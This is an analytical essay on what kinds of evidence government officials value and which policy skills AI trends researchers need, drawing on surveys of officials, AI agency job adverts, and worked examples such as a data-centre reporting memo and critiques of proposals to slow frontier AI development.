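Outsiders can no longer easily work out how many models a threshold of 10²⁶ would capture. Costa's audit found no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026 in its sample. The Commission should be better able to count these models, because developers now have to send it their own compute figures for every model above 10²⁵. The experts could not use such notifications in 2025.

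## Which analytical habits policymakers value

The EU's rules are a single case, and officials elsewhere may want other things from an analyst. Most of the other evidence comes from local government, foreign policy and health, though job advertisements from government AI agencies provide some evidence about AI itself. In all these cases, the analysis officials act on or pay for can differ from the analysis that helps them decide well.

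### An experiment with local officials

In November 2025 the People Lab, a research group at Harvard Kennedy School, ran a conjoint experiment. This is a survey that randomly varies many features of an option to see which ones change people's choices. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports the answers of 1,713 employees of American cities and counties. Each participant imagined working for a fictional city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. They saw four tables, each comparing two programmes on 15 features, such as cost, political support and the method researchers had used to test the programme. After each one, they said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

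| Difference between programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Fits the city's existing processes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| Study of 5,000 people instead of 20 | 3.2 |
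| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

Participants gave a large effect about the same weight whatever method had produced it. This is more telling than the 28 points, which are unsurprising because few people would recommend a programme that did nothing. In the eviction scenario, the city's rate was 6%, and a large effect was a fall of 1.5 percentage points. A study of 20 renters could not have measured such a fall, because a single eviction would change its rate by five points. Yet participants were only slightly keener on a programme if the study had covered 5,000 renters rather than 20.

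Participants also rated the evidence 0.33 standard deviations more rigorous when the effect was large, although nothing else about the study had changed. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Small studies produce extreme results by chance more often than large ones, so the halo effect makes the results that most need checking seem more rigorous.

The way a result was expressed also affected participants' recommendations. A fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5% can be reported as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, 25%, or half a standard deviation. Participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave either of the other figures.

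To find out whether research includes what officials respond to, Spohn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an AI model, to check 15,995 research documents for the same features. About 88% described the method, but only about 30% gave costs and under 12% mentioned the political context. These counts are rough, because the model could misread a document and recorded only whether a feature appeared, not how well the document covered it. Fewer than 2% reported a replication. The study also lists replication among the things officials value most, but this overstates the evidence, since a replication helped a programme only when it found a larger effect than the original study.

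Only 0.7% of the 227,721 people the People Lab emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in research. About 77% were front-line staff or lower-level managers, and 2.5% held elected office. They chose social programmes for an imaginary city, with no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake. A minister weighing a forecast of AI capabilities could well behave differently. The study found no meaningful differences between roles or policy areas, which is mildly reassuring, but many subgroups were too small for such differences to show.

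### What officials say they want

Senior officials in Washington have valued case studies more than quantitative research. For *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) tried to contact 915 current and former national security officials, and 234 responded. Sixty per cent called case studies of contemporary events "very useful", but only 18% said the same of quantitative analysis and 4% of formal models, which describe behaviour in equations. Asked for an example of useless research, one official wrote "most any quantitative study".

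The officials surveyed objected mainly to technique for its own sake, and 64% found economics very useful. *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research, but see much of it as irrelevant* (Avey and Desch, 2014) describes economic analysis and opinion polling as the major exceptions to officials' dislike of quantitative work. Trends research probably belongs with these exceptions, because it mostly counts things and measures how fast they grow. But the respondents were a narrow group, fairly senior and overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, according to Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics*.

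A later survey by the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP, 2018) reached 625 people, including trade and development officials. Quantitative analysis was very useful to 36% of respondents and somewhat useful to another 48%. The difference from the earlier survey may not reflect a change in opinion, because the two surveys covered different kinds of officials. *Does social science inform foreign policy*, a paper on the later survey, reports important differences between national security officials and the others. TRIP also asked what kept officials' colleagues from using academic work. Lack of time was a very significant obstacle according to 56%, while 45% said the same of work being too abstract, 35% of work arriving too late, and only 11% of work being too quantitative.

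Few researchers have asked policymakers what evidence they want. *The Evidence Decision-Makers Want*, Clarke's 2019 review of 27 sources, found only six that had set out to do so, including Avey and Desch's survey. Across the 27 sources, officials wanted short, timely evidence that applied to their own area, with costs and a clear recommendation. They rejected a fixed ranking of methods with randomised trials at the top.

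Welsh officials made a similar distinction. For WCPP's *What counts as evidence for policy?* (2023), 34 people, including ministers, civil servants and academics, sorted statements about evidence by how far they agreed with them. The researchers found four outlooks. Some participants thought evidence should be rigorous and impartial, while others thought politics decides what counts as evidence. People of every outlook rejected the claim that all evidence is equal. This is compatible with Clarke's finding, because an official can refuse to rank every trial above every interview and still think some evidence is better than other evidence.

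It is harder to reconcile with the People Lab's results, in which officials treated a focus group and a randomised experiment as almost equally good. Choices, even hypothetical ones, are generally better evidence of what people value than the principles they state. Officials may value rigour in principle but not recognise it in a table. Participants who understood the features better, or had more research experience, seemed to pay more attention to method, though most of these differences disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

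Officials may also judge the researcher instead of the method. For *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 26 Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about the health researchers they chose to consult. The interviewees looked for competence, integrity and commitment to the policy's aims, and all of them wanted researchers to report findings faithfully. Half the politicians and a third of the civil servants criticised researchers who attacked policy with "guns blazing", especially those who made "wild claims or wild predictions".

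If officials do choose this way, careful work helps researchers by improving their reputation over several years, even if nobody notices the care taken in a particular memo. But reputation is an unreliable guide, because three quarters of the politicians found experts partly through their media profile, which is weak evidence of how carefully someone estimates. Haynes and colleagues found their interviewees through cases in which research had influenced policy, so these officials were probably keener on research than most.

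Personal contact matters in foreign policy as well. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 291 American officials, who could name up to three main sources of information on international affairs. Of these officials, 36% named professional networks and 20% named academic research. Yet 89% thought that university scholars should create new knowledge for policymakers, and 76% thought that they should serve as informal advisers. A researcher whom officials can phone is therefore likely to have more influence than one who only publishes.

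### What government AI agencies advertise for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (2025) advertises a job similar to a trends researcher's, in a team that briefs the government on where AI is heading. The institute wanted someone to do "rapid deep dives", forecast AI progress and analyse data. Candidates could specialise in computing power or in scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. They also had to write well for non-specialists and enjoy "scrappy and highly iterative work".

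Candidates for the AI Security Institute's *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness*, who would write the team's quick briefs, take a test that closely resembles the job. Before the interview, they choose a technical development from the past week and explain its implications to a senior policymaker in writing. A panel then questions them about it. Government experience is desirable but not required. Making recommendations is partly the job of the institute's *Strategy Associate*, who breaks down a problem, gathers evidence, makes a recommendation and follows it through to a decision. Unlike a lone adviser in a ministry, an analyst in a team like this can leave some of the adviser's work to colleagues.

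The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sought a technical specialist to track indicators of AI progress, analyse trends, evaluate American and foreign models, and brief officials. It asked for "excellent work at a rapid pace" and used a hiring rule for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. But applicants needed experience in machine learning or software engineering, so an analyst who had only compiled data and fitted trend lines might not have qualified. CAISI separately advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with leading AI companies.

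The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply for about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Two of the ten kinds of technology specialist listed closely match trends research. One covers chips, computing infrastructure and their supply chain, and the other covers forecasting, trends in AI capability and adoption, and the economics of AI. Technology specialists should be able to explain complex technical ideas clearly, while knowledge of EU policy is only "an asset". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office's safety staff are mostly technical, particularly in cybersecurity.

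All three agencies want people who can analyse trends and explain them plainly, and the British and American ones stress speed. None of the three asks trends specialists to show they can say how wrong an estimate might be, whereas Epoch AI asked for quantified uncertainty when it advertised for a consultations researcher. The omission is only weak evidence that governments don't care about this skill, because an employer may expect it from anyone with statistical training. Advertisements also don't show whom an agency hired or whether officials used the work.

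### Sizes and costs

Officials most clearly value an estimate of size when it describes what a policy option would do. The large effects in the People Lab's experiment were reductions in evictions, crime or burnout. A figure such as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP describes a model, and an official can't tell from it what any policy would achieve. An adviser could make it useful by estimating how many developers a higher compute threshold would exempt from the law's duties. That estimate takes the same skill but describes the effect of a choice the official can make.

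Participants reacted strongly to percentage changes, so advisers need to choose units carefully. If a higher threshold reduced the number of developers covered from 20 to 15, "a quarter fewer" and "five fewer" would both be right. The percentage would probably get more attention, so an honest adviser would print the counts of 20 and 15 beside it. Sizing is popular and useful, but the halo effect makes it risky. If officials take a big number as a sign of good research, an inflated estimate can win more support than a careful one.

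Cost influenced participants less than their budgets might suggest. Some "high-cost" programmes returned $3 for every $4 spent (a benefit-cost ratio of 3 to 4), but low cost still added only 5.7 points. Officials nonetheless need costing and often lack it. In several of the studies Clarke reviewed, tight budgets led decision-makers to look for research on cost-effectiveness, and most of the documents that Spohn and colleagues checked gave no costs.

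Trends researchers usually estimate what a developer pays for a training run. An official considering a new threshold needs to know what the regulator would spend on staff and what companies would spend on compliance, so researchers would have to estimate those costs too. They can break these totals into parts as they do for training runs, but with salaries and working hours as inputs instead of chip prices.

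### Company claims and short deadlines

Officials in the experiment hardly reacted to the quality of evidence, but the policymakers in Clarke's review wanted help screening out biased or misleading information. The two findings are consistent if officials prefer to have someone else judge the evidence before it reaches them. Governments pay people to do this. The testing team described in the AI Security Institute's *AI Model Evaluations Strategy Delivery Lead* evaluates leading companies' models, often before their release. The European Commission's technology specialists may investigate possible breaches of the AI Act.

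Such spending is better evidence of demand than a survey answer. Checking AI companies' figures is also valuable because the companies have a commercial interest in what officials believe about their models. Officials may still undervalue a check that confirms a company's figure, since nothing visible changes. But they can then rely on the figure more safely, and an adviser should tell them so.

The evidence is most consistent on the value of speed. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle in TRIP's survey, Australian officials valued researchers who were available at very short notice, and the British and American agencies advertise for people who work fast. How useful a quick answer is depends on how precise it has to be. Epoch AI's early estimate of the cost of the extra training behind DeepSeek's R1 was about three times too high. An official could still have used it to learn months sooner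 whether such training cost closer to $1 million or $100 million, but a grant based on it would have been far too large.

A quick figure can also stay in use long after better data arrive, as the estimate of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query did. An adviser can reduce this risk by dating the figure, giving its likely error and promising an updated figure by a set date. None of these studies measured whether officials reward an analyst for returning with a correction. A correction still helps officials, particularly if they have repeated the first figure in public.

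### Doubt about trends and estimates

Officials show little sign of rewarding researchers who doubt a trend. In the People Lab's experiment, information about method, sample size and statistical significance had only small effects. Some of the Australian interviewees found critics unhelpful, and once a government had settled on a policy, they seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side". Researchers' doubts are therefore most likely to change a decision if they are raised early, while officials are still comparing options.

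An analyst who tests a trend before extending it may still gain trust, since the same officials disliked wild predictions. But in AI, a forecast can sound wild and be right, and METR's long-run trend turned out far too low for early 2026. An analyst should look as hard for reasons growth might be faster than the trend as for reasons it might be slower. If the evidence supports a startling forecast, toning it down to sound reasonable would misrepresent the research.

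Doubt can protect a decision even when readers ignore it, if the adviser applies it to the number before writing the memo. Suppose a company reports that its AI tool cut the time needed to process benefit claims by 40%. The figure comes from a small trial with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Similar tools have cut processing time by 10% on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best estimate lies between the two figures:

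10 + (40 − 10) × 10² / (10² + 15²) = 19%

The fraction, about 0.31 here, is the weight given to the company's trial. A much larger trial, with a standard error of 3 points, would have a weight of 0.92, and the estimate would be 38%. An official who looks only at the size of the effect would see 19% for the weak trial and 38% for the strong one, so the quality of the method would affect the decision even though the official never considered it.

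This adjustment depends on the 10% figure for similar tools, which rests partly on a judgement about which tools are similar. Haynes and colleagues found that politicians were particularly wary of researchers who "finessed" data, so the adviser should print the company's 40% beside the adjusted figure and explain the difference in a sentence. The official can then reject the adjusted figure if they disagree with the comparison.

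An analyst can combine growth rates in a similar way. Projecting o3's time horizon forward to February 2026 gives 5.4 hours at the slowest growth rate and 20 hours at the fastest. The geometric mean of the two is about 10 hours, close to the measured 12. But the measurement is very uncertain and the example was chosen with hindsight, so it only illustrates the method.

Officials seem more willing to use uncertainty when an adviser ties it directly to the conclusion. TRIP asked officials how they would react if a certain share of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States, and varied the share at random. When 52% of experts agreed, 27% of officials said they would be more likely to support the policy. This rose to 56% of officials when 74% of experts agreed, and to 77% when 93% did. The officials were predicting their own reactions to an unnamed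 policy, and agreement among experts is not the same as a probability. Still, the pattern is much stronger than the 4.2 points for statistical significance in the People Lab's experiment, which included p-values or standard errors in some tables.

Avey and colleagues' 2022 survey also suggests that officials are more uncertain than a yes-or-no answer shows. They asked officials whether China would use military force against Taiwan in the following year. Of the 120 who could answer only yes, no or "do not know", 75% said no. Another 123 estimated the chance on a scale from 0 to 100, and only four of them chose 0. The median answer was between 10 and 19. An adviser who reported only the "no" would leave out a risk that most of these officials thought was real.

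Officials therefore benefit from knowing an estimate's error range whenever it includes a point at which they would act differently, whether or not they reward the analyst for stating it. If every plausible value is above a legal threshold, an official with five minutes needs to know only that.

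## Skills trends analysts have to learn for policy work

Nobody appears to have measured which skills trends researchers lack when they start advising governments. The closest evidence comes from AI safety employers, careers advisers, and scientists who moved into policy jobs. Their accounts agree fairly well, but they describe skill gaps in other groups, and trends researchers may have different ones.

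### What scientists and employers report

The most detailed account comes from the Scientific Citizenship Initiative (2020), a programme at Harvard Medical School. In summer 2019 it interviewed 26 people in American science policy: ten scientists with doctorates who had left academia, eight people trained in public policy, and eight senior staff who had hired or mentored such people.

All three groups named written and spoken communication most often as a skill the work needs. The scientists said they started out knowing little about how government works and had to learn to work quickly and keep things confidential. The senior staff mostly agreed. Interviewees trained in policy added that scientists struggle to be brief and to see that stating facts may not persuade anyone. Policy graduates, by contrast, knew less about technical subjects, and the senior staff found them less disciplined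 with data and statistics.

The scientists also said where they had learned various common job skills. Their degrees were the main source for only three: knowledge of their field, data analysis, and gathering and interpreting information. A trends researcher's job mostly uses those same three skills. The scientists had learned to manage deadlines, lead teams and work with outsiders mostly through activities that weren't part of their degrees.

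The study's organisers found the interviewees through personal and professional contacts, and all of the scientists had successfully moved into policy. The interviews therefore can't show which skill gaps stopped others from making the move. The senior staff refused to generalise about scientists because they thought individuals differed too much.

Evidence from AI employers is newer but less specific. For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke with more than ten hiring managers, some in policy. Their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that employers often want research skills combined with something else, such as management or policy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which gathered the published evidence in late April 2026, warns that the only sources on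 many questions are outdated or unreliable.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, political and bureaucratic skills are critical in some government jobs, especially those that involve elected officials and their staff, but matter less in jobs that mostly involve working with other researchers. The guide counts forecasting and measurement as a form of policy research, with Epoch AI as its example. A trends researcher may therefore need to learn little to answer a ministry's technical questions, but a lot about politics and bureaucracy to become a minister's adviser.

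### Turning a finding into a recommendation

Trends researchers who publish short data analyses can already write briefly, but they have less practice at saying what someone should do about a finding. Smith and Cairney, two professors who study how governments use evidence, point out that evidence can reduce uncertainty but does not settle how to interpret a problem or what to do about it. An official who receives only the finding has to work out its consequences alone. One of the Harvard interviewees thought scientists avoided taking positions because they wanted to be thorough and feared looking political.

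Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule that would make companies report each large new AI data centre, and that about 30 new sites a year would have to report if the rule applied today. The rule would take effect in mid-2028, 18 months from now. That is enough time for two doublings, so if the country follows the world trend, companies would by then be adding capacity four times as fast.

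The number of reports depends on the size of new sites as well as on total capacity, so it may not quadruple when capacity does. If new sites stay the same size, the ministry would receive 120 reports a year. But Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If all new sites grew that fast, they would be 5.9 times as large by mid-2028, and about 20 of them would provide the new capacity. A few more might report, because some sites that are now too small would have crossed the threshold. The trend is therefore consistent with roughly 20 to 120 reports a year.

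The adviser then needs the cost. If a full check takes ten working days and an employee works 220 days a year, 20 reports would need one person and 120 would need five or six. The memo might read as follows, with the lines from trend analysis in italics:

> To: Deputy Minister. We need a decision by 15 January, before the consultation opens. We recommend requiring a one-page report from every new data centre above the threshold, but checking only the 30 largest in full each year. This would take at most two of our three staff. The rule starts in mid-2028. *By then, companies will probably be adding AI computing capacity about four times as fast as today, and we could receive anywhere from 20 to 120 reports a year.* Checking every report in full would take one to six staff. We could also keep raising the threshold so that only the 30 largest new sites report, which would take one or two staff,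 but we would know nothing about the other sites. Operators will say that reports could reveal their plans to competitors, so we would keep the reports confidential. The energy ministry collects similar data and wants a single form. Our lawyers think the existing statistics law is enough, but it does not allow fines. Our advice would change if they changed their view, because we would need a new law. It would also change *if growth in new capacity slowed from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, because we would receive at most about 55 reports*, and three staff could check them all.

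Only three sentences or parts of sentences come from trend analysis. The staff numbers use the same kind of arithmetic, but with inputs from the ministry. For the rest, somebody had to ask the lawyers, call the energy ministry and listen to the operators. The nine-month doubling time doesn't appear because the deputy minister has no use for it. The range is sixfold, but the adviser can make a firm recommendation because the ministry could afford the chosen option at either end.

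### When forecasters write policy

Forecasters have recently gone further and designed rules themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, responded on 5 August with *How to pace the US frontier*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed four ways for the government to slow development at home. They had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and called them tentative.

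| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve outside customers | Whether any computing goes to improving models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | The shares, and whether companies publish the research |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Which uses count as AI research |
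| Risk cap | Each company stays below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | How large the risk is |

The proposals show what forecasters are good at. Lifland and colleagues quantified the rules and used a model of AI progress to project their effects. They assumed that the safety research would also help capabilities, as much as another 5% of computing would. They expected companies to pass off ordinary research as safety research, so they proposed making companies publish the work, which would mean that a company that cheated gave its discoveries to competitors. They would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it later.

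In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the same group, Marsh calls this kind of testing "scenario scrutiny". The analyst follows a proposal's effects through an imagined future to see whether the proposal still helps. Policy advisers could benefit from adopting this forecasters' habit.

The numbers still need checking. Lifland and colleagues supposed that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk cap could reduce this to around 40%. With three companies, they calculated, each could be allowed about 1% a month. If the monthly risk is constant, those figures fit a dangerous period of 17 months:

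1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 40%

The 18-month estimate assumes there are no rules, but the rules are meant to lengthen that period. If it lasted 30 months, a 1% cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a cap of about 0.6%. The 1% was only an illustration, but an official who copied it into a regulation would permit more risk than intended.

### Drafting rules that other people can apply

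A legal rule has to work for people who never met its designer and may want to evade it. The drafter defines each term, says who must do what by when, and provides for disputes and exceptions.

The proposal on older models shows how much drafting remains after the idea is clear. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its release. If each adjustment restarts the nine-month clock, a company would have a reason to leave faults unrepaired. If adjustments never restart it, a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely and using it for research. A drafter would have to choose a rule in between, such as restarting the clock once later training passes a set share of the original compute, and then define how to count that compute.

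Such definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework for leaving "critical safety incident" undefined. It compares the case to a 2022 American law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed the law, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

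The same framework would make developers submit models to CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. How much the rule restrains developers therefore depends on how fast CAISI can test models. A trends researcher could help by estimating how many models will arrive each year and how many staff-weeks the tests need. If CAISI could test only half the models in time, developers could release the other half without completed tests.

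Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because they use a measurable quantity as a proxy for the danger that lawmakers care about. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for what happens when such a proxy stops working. Its two causes are careless drafting and unforeseen changes in technology. Trends researchers are well placed to warn about changes in technology, but would usually need a lawyer to spot the careless drafting.

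### Knowing who can decide

An adviser also has to know who can adopt a proposal, under which law, and how long they would need. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the US government could require companies to slow down "today with essentially no further preparation", but they did not name a law that would authorise any of their four options or an agency that would enforce them. They mentioned only in passing that some proposals might need Congress. Their broader list of ideas included the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, but only as a possible way to control the supply of computing power.

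Several readers objected. In the longest comment, a reader argued that no existing statute mentions limits on training runs or the use of computing, and that presidents have never used their emergency economic powers in this way. Writing a regulation under an existing law routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and companies can then sue. The reader expected the whole process to take four to six years if it required a new law and an agency to enforce it. A process that began in August 2026 would then end between 2030 and 2032. The AI Futures team was confident that aggressive slowing would be justified by the time AI fully automates software engineering, and its own median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030.

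Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as after the attacks of September 2001, and that the administration had already pressured AI companies without a specific law. These blog comments are weak evidence about American law, but an official would raise the same objection, and the proposals don't answer it.

Identifying the legal power a policy would rely on can also change the policy. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggested an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from competition law when they make government-approved voluntary agreements. Hammond's proposal would let companies share safety practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays. This may be easier to start than a compulsory rule, but a company could decline to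 join.

Auditors' access raises the same issue. The proposals rely on auditors having access like an employee's. One reader noted that the main existing example, METR's access to Anthropic, is voluntary. A company could withdraw such access just when an audit threatened to delay a model. Bank examiners don't have this problem because they have a legal right to access.

By contrast, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, specified who should act on each of the 23 recommendations in its August 2026 report about the same open letter. They are addressed to bodies such as Congress, the White House or a particular agency, and one is for Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The institute also favours measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared acceleration never comes, so officials can support them without accepting the forecast.

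The think tank had an easier task, since it recommended preparations and left the hardest question, where to set the limits, for later. Readers also can't tell from its report how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, which Lifland and colleagues at least tried to estimate. An official would want to know both where to set the limits and how much a slowdown would help.

### Building agreement

Even an official with clear legal authority usually needs other people's consent. An adviser has to find out who could block a proposal, what they want, and which changes would win their support without defeating the proposal's purpose. In the invented memo, offering the energy ministry a joint form might be enough. Changing a compute threshold would also involve companies, legislators and, in the European Union, national governments.

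*Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine* (Cairney and Oliver, 2017) reviews health research on why officials ignore evidence and compares it with theories of how governments make policy. Many people at several levels of government share the decision, and each body has its own rules about whom it listens to, but Cairney and Oliver argue that researchers often imagine a single centre of power that will act once it has the facts. They advise researchers to learn "where the action is", join coalitions and expect this to take years.

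Analysts who lack this skill tend to write proposals that treat "the government" as one person. A reader of the AI Futures proposals made this complaint and pointed out that congressional elections were three months away. Political support also affects which evidence officials act on. In the People Lab's experiment, favourable politics helped a programme more than a stronger research method did.

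Forecasters can apply their usual methods to politics. Kokotajlo has changed an estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the group's international plan, according to Lawfare's summary of a podcast interview. An adviser could make similar estimates for each stage of a proposal. If it has a 60% chance of passing a committee, then a 50% chance of passing on the floor, then a 70% chance of surviving in court, its overall chance is 21%. Extra effort is most useful at the stage where it would improve the odds most, which may not be the stage with the lowest odds.

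Timing matters too. Smith and Cairney describe "windows of opportunity", short periods when officials are paying attention to a problem but have time to consider only solutions that are already workable. Brundage (2024), who has worked at OpenAI and the US Department of Energy, warns that a paper published in February may be less useful than the same paper published in January. This counts in favour of the AI Futures team's haste, because a rough proposal that lawyers can improve during the autumn may do more good than a careful one that arrives after officials have moved on.

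### Other people's goals and discretion

Researchers inside government also have less autonomy than academics, Brundage writes, because their employers mainly value them for helping the organisation decide and act. Suppose a minister has promised to reduce paperwork for small companies and asks how to change a compute-based reporting threshold. An essay on why compute is a poor measure of danger may be correct, but it wouldn't help the minister choose a threshold. An analyst would be more helpful by identifying the threshold that exempts the most small companies while still covering the largest models, and adding a sentence on the weakness of the measure.

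One of the senior staff in the Harvard study said that scientists need to understand that "science policy is about policy, not science". The minister chooses the goal, but an adviser should still give the same estimate whatever that goal is.

Discretion may be the hardest adjustment for someone trained at an institute that publishes its data and reasoning. An official who receives a developer's compute figure under the EU's rules will generally have to keep it confidential, even if it shows that a public estimate is wrong by a factor of three. A careless remark to a former colleague could reveal a trade secret or an unannounced decision. Brundage adds that government researchers find it harder to publish because readers may mistake their papers for official positions. He also notes that policy documents often don't credit the people who wrote them.

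Recording assumptions is still worthwhile in confidential work, since the next adviser, an auditor or a court may need the notes.

### Whether persuasion costs an analyst their neutrality

Some researchers would refuse to do coalition work because they think it would damage their neutrality. Cairney and Oliver take this worry seriously but think that staying out also has drawbacks. They distinguish uncertainty, which is a lack of information, from ambiguity, which means that people can see the same problem in several ways. More data reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether the rapid growth of AI computing is mainly a safety problem, an energy problem or an economic success. Researchers who leave that argument to others will end up answering questions that those people have framed.

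The most effective ways of framing a problem can be unpleasant. Policymakers have little time and rely partly on emotion, habit and existing beliefs, so simple stories with heroes and villains work well. Cairney and Oliver place the possible responses on a spectrum. At one end is the "pure scientist", who supplies evidence with little thought for its use. Further along is the "honest broker", a term from the political scientist Roger Pielke's 2007 book of that name. Pielke's honest broker sets out a range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. At the far end are researchers who persuade or even manipulate.

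Exaggeration may win attention quickly, but a reputation for objectivity helps a researcher build lasting relationships in government. Campaigning researchers have reportedly distorted data, for example by giving inaccurate figures for child abuse. One compromise is to build a reputation for reliability while explaining what the evidence means in terms of beliefs the policymaker already holds. Nobody appears to have systematically compared which kinds of contact between researchers and policymakers work best, so arguments for either approach rest mostly on theory and experience.

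Trends researchers have a particular reason for caution. Companies, investors and governments with opposing interests can all use Epoch AI's figures. If the institute campaigned for a lower compute threshold, its opponents would distrust its forecasts of how many models the threshold would cover, and that distrust could do harm even if the forecasts were sound. Brundage makes the related point that others may regard people in industry as informed but seldom as neutral.

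The danger comes mainly from public campaigning and letting a preferred policy influence an estimate. A private memo recommending how best to reach a minister's own goal is much less risky, particularly if it also sets out the alternatives. Analysts who want to campaign can reduce the damage by publishing their data and method first, so that opponents can check them. Lifland and colleagues did something similar when they disclosed that their team disagreed about whether to start slowing AI development immediately. But their case for regulation still depends on their own forecasts, so readers who doubt the forecasts have little reason to accept it.

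### Learning the skills or sharing the work

An analyst could learn all this or work with people who already know it. The Harvard study supports working together, since the scientists were strong where the policy graduates were weak, and vice versa. Its organisers concluded that science policy teams should include both. The British AI Security Institute already divides its work this way. Specialisation also saves time, because few trends researchers will ever draft as well as a government lawyer, and months spent trying would take them away from the work they do best.

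The opposing argument is that partners can catch each other's mistakes only if they know something about each other's work. A lawyer may not know that developers keep training a model after its release, and an engineer who does know may not see why it matters to a legal definition. Small organisations often can't afford to hire two people, and BlueDot's hiring managers wanted staff who could lead work independently. The same Harvard study advises individuals to fill the gaps in their training before changing careers.

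Analysts probably don't need to learn every policy skill themselves. Every analyst who advises officials should learn to write a memo, find out who can make a decision, and keep information confidential, because these tasks come up in almost every conversation and a colleague can't easily do them instead. Drafting law and building coalitions take much longer to learn, and mistakes have serious consequences, so it makes sense to leave them to specialists. Analysts still need to know enough to bring in a specialist before a proposal is finished.

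The senior staff in the Harvard study recommended fellowships and internships more often than any other way to learn these skills, and one interviewee thought it took about eight months to understand how government works. Several American fellowships last about that long. TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a similar scheme for scientists that also covers federal agencies. Courses are shorter, and BlueDot's course on governing frontier AI takes six full days. That may be enough to learn the main debates, but it is hardly enough to learn how a ministry works.

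In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety suggested ways to prepare for jobs in the field. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for European AI policy, and the MATS Program, which trains researchers. The ranking reflects which programmes these leaders know and think well of, so it doesn't show that the programmes work. Also, few of the leaders are likely to hire for a ministry.

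The success of alumni is also weak evidence, because fellowships choose people who would probably have done well anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Both groups could write a memo from the same data before the programme and again a year later, and former officials could mark the memos without knowing who wrote them. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 64 people in each group, which is probably several years' intake for a small fellowship. No programme appears to have published such a comparison.
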